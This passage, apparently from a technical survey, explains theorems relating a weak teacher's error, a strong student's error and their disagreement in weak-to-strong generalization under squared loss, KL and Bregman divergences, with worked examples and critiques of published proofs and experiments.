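- **Convexity.** The class contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Linear functions on top of a fixed representation qualify, so the theorem covers fine-tuning that changes only the last layer of a regression model.
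- **Realizability.** The class contains the true function.

### A picture in the plane

Suppose there are only two inputs. A model is then a point in the plane whose coordinates are its two predictions. Let the truth be (0, 0) and the teacher (3, 4), and suppose the student can only predict 0 on the second input, so that its class is the horizontal axis. Training picks the point on the axis closest to the teacher, which is (3, 0). Adding up squared distances gives

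25 (teacher's error) = 9 (student's error) + 16 (disagreement)

This is Pythagoras' theorem. The student copied the teacher's mistake on the first input in full but could not copy the mistake on the second, which accounts for the whole gain of 16. A student that could represent every pair of predictions would end up at (3, 4) and gain nothing. The ideal class therefore contains the truth but cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

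If the truth is instead at (3, 3), off the axis, the student still ends up at (3, 0), but its error is now 9 and the teacher's is only 1. Their disagreement of 16 comes mostly from correct information that the student could not represent.

Convexity also matters. If the truth is again at (0, 0) and the class contains only two functions, (0, 0) and (6, 4), training picks (6, 4) because it is closer to the teacher. The student's error is then 52, compared with the teacher's 25. If the class also contained the line segment between the two points, the student would be at about (3.9, 2.6), with an error of 22.2 and a disagreement of 2.8.

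When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their weak and strong networks in a simulation, realizability no longer held, and the student's disagreement with its teacher matched its loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data. The simpler network learned the better representation in that case, so size alone does not determine which model is "strong".

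They also tested the inequality on three datasets of molecular properties, with a 12-layer pretrained model as the student and eight much smaller teachers. They describe the gain as closely tracking the disagreement, but in all 24 averages in their tables, the student's error was above the teacher's error minus the disagreement. With the best teacher on one dataset, this difference was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. On another, the difference was −0.89, an impossible value for an error, and the student's error was 1.39. The exact theorem's inequality therefore did not hold on this data, presumably because the class did not contain the truth and the training sets were small. The difference was still useful for choosing a teacher, since the teacher with the lowest value produced the best student on two of the three datasets.

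### Theorem 3: the same inequality for KL divergence

Yao and colleagues replace squared distance with KL divergence. Because the order of the two models now matters, they train the student with reverse KL, which puts the student first and minimises d(f, F_w) over the student's class. If the class is convex and contains the truth, then

d(F*, F_sw) ≤ d(F*, F_w) − d(F_sw, F_w)

Unlike Theorems 1 and 2, which concern classifiers whose probabilities add up to 1 on each input, Theorem 3 has an unusual setting. It concerns regression models with a single positive output, rescaled so that the outputs over all inputs add up to 1. If the true values on three inputs are 8, 1 and 1, then F* is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Predictions of 16, 2 and 2 rescale to the same three numbers and have zero error, so d depends only on the relative sizes of the predictions.

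The proof is a projection argument, and it is sound:

1. For any function g, d(g, F_w) = d(g, F_sw) + d(F_sw, F_w) + R(g), where R(g) is the sum over inputs of (g − F_sw) · log(F_sw/F_w).
2. Let g be a small step from the student towards the truth, g = F_sw + t · (F* − F_sw). Realizability and convexity ensure that g is in the class. No function in the class is closer to the teacher than the student is, so d(g, F_sw) + R(g) cannot be negative.
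3. R(g) equals t · R(F*), while d(g, F_sw) shrinks like t². For small enough t the first term dominates, so R(F*) cannot be negative.
4. Setting g = F* in step 1 and dropping R(F*) gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the teacher's rescaled outputs on the three inputs are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the student's representation does not distinguish the second input from the third, so the student must give them equal outputs. Minimizing reverse KL gives the student outputs (0.556, 0.222, 0.222). The teacher's error is 0.237 and the student's is 0.132. The difference, 0.105, is exactly the disagreement d(F_sw, F_w).

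Convexity is a harder condition to meet in classification. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which exponentiates scores and rescales them into probabilities (with two classes it reduces to the sigmoid), and averaging two such classifiers generally gives something outside the class. For example, the models sigmoid(w · z) have one adjustable weight w. On inputs z = 1 and z = 2, the weight 0 gives probabilities (0.50, 0.50) and the weight 3 gives (0.95, 1.00), which average to about (0.73, 0.75). But any model in the class that gives 0.73 on the first input gives 0.88 on the second. Theorem 3 therefore does not cover the language-model experiment, whose students also trained with forward KL.

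### What changes under standard training

Ordinary cross-entropy training corresponds to forward KL, which puts the teacher first and minimises d(F_w, f). For this case Yao and colleagues prove a corollary with the order reversed throughout:

d(F_sw, F*) ≤ d(F_w, F*) − d(F_w, F_sw)

It needs an extra condition, that the sum over inputs of

(F_sw − F_w) · (F*/F_sw − 1 − log(F*/F_sw))

is not positive. The second factor is never negative, and it is large where the student's output is far from the truth in ratio. So the student must generally give lower outputs than its teacher in the places where the student is most wrong. Nobody can check this without the true labels, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it will not always hold.

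The condition is needed for a gain as large as the disagreement, but not for the weaker guarantee that the student is no worse than its teacher. Assume again that the class is convex and contains the truth. A small step from the student towards the truth cannot lower the training loss, so the slope of the loss in that direction is at least 0. This means the sum of F* · F_w/F_sw is at most 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(F_w/F_sw), weighted by F*, is at most the logarithm of that sum, which is at most 0. This average is the student's error minus the teacher's, with both errors measured in the usual order d(F*, ·).

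In the three-input example, forward KL selects the student (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is less extreme than the one reverse KL selects.

| True outputs | Teacher's error | Error after forward KL | Error after reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.237 | 0.193 | 0.132 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.154 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Both students beat the teacher in both rows. The reverse KL student gains 0.105 each time, as the theorem requires. The forward KL student gains only 0.045 in the first row, less than either measure of disagreement, but it gains 0.134 in the second, where it beats the reverse KL student despite having the weaker guarantee.

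An exact result also holds for softmax classifiers, even though the class is not convex. It follows from a well-known Pythagorean identity in information geometry. Suppose that training changes only the last layer and reaches the minimum of the cross-entropy loss. The differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities then average to zero when weighted by any feature in the student's representation. If the class contains the truth, this makes the corollary's inequality an equality, with no extra condition. However, d(F_sw, F*) weights mistakes by the student's own probabilities and is infinite when the true labels are certain, so the result gives no information about the usual error on such data.

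### Imperfect classes and limited data

Theorem 4 drops realizability and lets the student train on n examples instead of the whole distribution. Let ε = d(F*, F_s) be the error of the strong ceiling. The version proved in the appendix states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(F*, F_sw) ≤ d(F*, F_w) − d(F_sw, F_w) + O(√ε) + O(√(C/n)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

Here C measures the complexity of the student's class, and the O-notation omits constant factors. The result still requires convexity and reverse KL. A second corollary gives the forward-KL version, under the same extra condition as before.

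The formula in the main text omits the O(√ε) term, although the paragraph below it discusses the term. Without this term, the theorem would be false. If the teacher's error is zero and the student class does not contain the truth, then with unlimited data the formula would require the student's error to be negative.

The appendix also gives too fast a rate for the terms that depend on n. It shows that the trained student's loss is within about 1/√n of the best possible loss, then assumes that the student's outputs are equally close to the best student's. But near a minimum, a small difference in loss can accompany a much larger difference in outputs. Pinsker's inequality repairs the step, but the terms then shrink like the fourth root of 1/n, the rate Charikar and colleagues give for squared loss. With 16 times as much data, the guaranteed terms would halve, not fall to a quarter as the published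 rate implies. A faster rate may well hold for particular classes, but this proof doesn't establish it.

### The synthetic experiment

Yao and colleagues tested Theorems 3 and 4 on artificial data, adapting a design by Charikar and colleagues. The inputs were 8-dimensional Gaussian vectors. A randomly initialised 16-layer network turned each input into 16 features, and a random linear function of those features defined a task. The teacher and student each had their own fixed representation and learned only a linear function on top of it. For each of 100 tasks, the teacher trained on 2,000 correctly labelled points, the student trained on 2,000 points labelled by the teacher, and another 2,000 points were the test set.

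They produced the representations in three ways. In the realizable case, the student had the target network itself and the teacher a pretrained 2-layer network. In the second, both were pretrained, the teacher with 2 layers and the student with 8. In the third, both were copies of the target network with random noise added to the weights, far more for the teacher. (The main text and the appendix disagree on some details, such as whether pretraining used 20 tasks or 10.)

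When Yao et al. plotted each task's gain against its disagreement, the points clustered around the line where the two are equal. This held for both reverse KL and forward KL, for which they measured the errors in reversed order.

The theory predicts equality in the realizable case, so the plot is mainly a check that training worked. A linear class usually extends beyond the student both towards the truth and away from it. The small step in the proof can then go in either direction, which forces R(F*) to be exactly zero. The other two cases are more informative, because they suggest that the error terms in Theorem 4 can be small when the student's representation is only approximately right. But the experiments used representations built to approximate the target, and a language model's representation is not guaranteed to do so. The paper also does not explain how it made the outputs of linear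 functions positive. Dividing positive outputs by their total keeps the class convex, but applying a softmax across the inputs would not.

### Reverse KL on language models

In the group's next paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved the inequality of Theorem 3 for classification, where the probabilities add up to 1 on each input, still assuming a convex class that contains the truth. They also gave a valid proof of the lower half of Theorem 1, with a constant of √2/γ, twice the constant in the repaired bound.

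Yao et al.'s practical argument for reverse KL is that forward KL makes a student cover every answer to which the teacher assigns some probability, including unreliable ones, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. They compared the two on CAI-Harmless and on a second preference dataset about helpfulness. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student. With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12.

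On three pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reverse KL beat forward KL by 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points in accuracy. This gap is too small to count as evidence, because forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy are equivalent as training losses, yet their accuracies in the same table differ by up to 0.32 points. Reverse cross-entropy did better, beating ordinary cross-entropy by 0.70 points with the 7B teacher and 14B student.

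Reverse and forward KL differed most clearly when Yao and colleagues corrupted the teacher's labels by swapping the probabilities of the two replies. With 30% of the labels swapped, GPT-2-Medium taught by GPT-2-Base reached 90.0% with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With half of them swapped, reverse KL did worse, at 45.4% against 54.0%. Each figure comes from a single run.

In 2 of the 12 GPT-2 settings, the student did worse than its teacher even with a reverse loss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail for complex models and small training sets. Accuracy can also fall while KL error improves, so these cases do not show which assumption failed.

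### Weakening the assumptions

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, independently derived the reverse-KL inequality as one case of a general theorem about Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. Each measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. A generalised Pythagorean inequality holds for all of them, so the argument from the plane carries over, again assuming the class is convex and contains the truth.

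Yao et al. then address the softmax problem by training k logistic output layers on the same representation, instead of one, and using a weighted average of their probabilities. With k = 2, the student can produce the average (0.73, 0.75), which no single sigmoid model could. As k grows, the class becomes closer to convex and the extra error term in their bound vanishes. In experiments on language and vision data, the gain already tracked the disagreement at k = 100. But the larger class can also imitate more of the teacher's mistakes, so making the guarantee more secure may also make the guaranteed gain smaller.

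*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias–Variance Decomposition*, published at ICML 2026 by a group that includes Wei Yao, Ziqiao Wang and Yong Liu, needs neither convexity nor realizability. It treats teacher and student as random, because both depend on the data they happened to train on, and bounds the average over training runs:

average student error ≤ average teacher error − average disagreement + residual

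The residual is zero when the student's predictions match those of its "posterior mean teacher", the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. (For KL divergence, this is an average of log-probabilities.) Suppose the truth is 0 and the teacher predicts 2 or 4 with equal probability, depending on its training data, while the student always predicts 3. With squared distance, the teacher's average error is 10, the student's is 9 and the disagreement is 1. The student has removed the teacher's random variation but kept its systematic error of 3.

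The theorem is weaker when the teacher does not vary, because the posterior mean teacher is then the teacher itself. The residual vanishes only if the student matches the truth or copies the teacher exactly, in which case it gains nothing. For squared distance, the residual is twice the student's distance from the truth times its distance from the posterior mean teacher. In both versions of the example in the plane, this is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. With the truth at (3, 3), the bound is 1 − 16 + 24 = 9, which is exactly the student's error. With the truth at (0, 0), the bound is 25 − 16 + 24 = 33. This is larger than the teacher's error of 25, so it does not show that the student improved, although Charikar and colleagues' theorem gives the student's exact error of 9.

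The paper also gives an example in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. As the student grows, the residual goes to zero while the disagreement stays positive, so a large enough student must beat its teacher on average. Size does not play this role in the earlier theorems. For classification, the analysis favours students with confident predictions. In the paper's experiments, combining ordinary and reverse cross-entropy consistently improved performance.

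None of these theorems explains how a student acquires a representation that makes the truth easy to learn. Realizability is the assumption that it has one, and Yao and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the size and diversity of pretraining data. The 2026 study of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints supports this. But the truth may still lie outside the student's class for a particular task, and the example with the truth at (3, 3) shows how badly the student can do in that case.
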